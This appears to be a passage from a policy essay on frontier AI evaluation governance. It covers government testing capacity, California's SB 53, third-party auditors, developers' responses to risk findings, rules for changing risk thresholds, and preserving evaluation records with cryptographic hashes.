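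**Government institutes** don't need a developer's fees, and a law could give them a right of access. Their main problem is capacity. IFP, a think tank, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. If a full review costs $2 million, that would pay for 42 a year, enough to review 14 models three times each, with nothing left for CAISI's other work. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and recommends private auditors under public supervision. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in that recommendation, but the point about hiring is reasonable. Governments can also act for political reasons, and the Fable 5 order raised the suspicion that this had happened.

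California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and has government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by producing evidence for later laws.

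This division makes sense for re-evaluation, because developers have the expertise and the public needs someone else to check the results. But Singer and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Until it does, the state will be better at collecting companies' claims than at verifying them. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that in September the governor signed laws creating standards for independent verifiers and a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies with the most powerful systems.

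More outside testing won't help much if companies can ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of them (86%), the study found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the figure is not the share they ignored, but outsiders can't tell which ones they fixed. The study documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings it could track, but only one case involved binding action.

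Developers should run the frequent tests, and outside auditors should carry out the full reviews. A government body should set the longest permitted interval, retest a few models itself, and choose the auditors, paying them from a levy on developers. Developers should have to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date.

### Who may change a threshold

A developer that has just exceeded a threshold shouldn't be the one to raise it alone, but thresholds sometimes need to change. METR's compromise is to show outsiders a new threshold before any test that uses it, which deals with the worst abuse. For the most serious risks, it would be safer to also require approval from the auditor or a regulator before raising a threshold. A developer should be able to lower a threshold immediately, because setting it too low mostly costs money.

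If a model fails under the old threshold and passes under a new one, the safety case should record both results, their dates, and the reason for changing the threshold. Readers can then judge whether the developer changed it because of evidence or for convenience.

The record needs enough detail for someone to repeat the test, including the model version, prompts, scaffold, token budget, number of tries and full transcripts. The developer also has to keep the model's weights after it leaves the market, or nobody will be able to check an old result.

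State laws leave much of re-evaluation to the companies. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence to keep. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer's control over evaluators' notes can undermine the evaluators' independence. An outside body should therefore hold a dated copy of the notes, with dangerous details sealed.

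If a developer won't hand over a copy, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, at release. Changing even one character would produce a different code, so the developer couldn't later pass off an edited version as the original. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it doesn't prove that they were accurate or complete when the developer wrote them.
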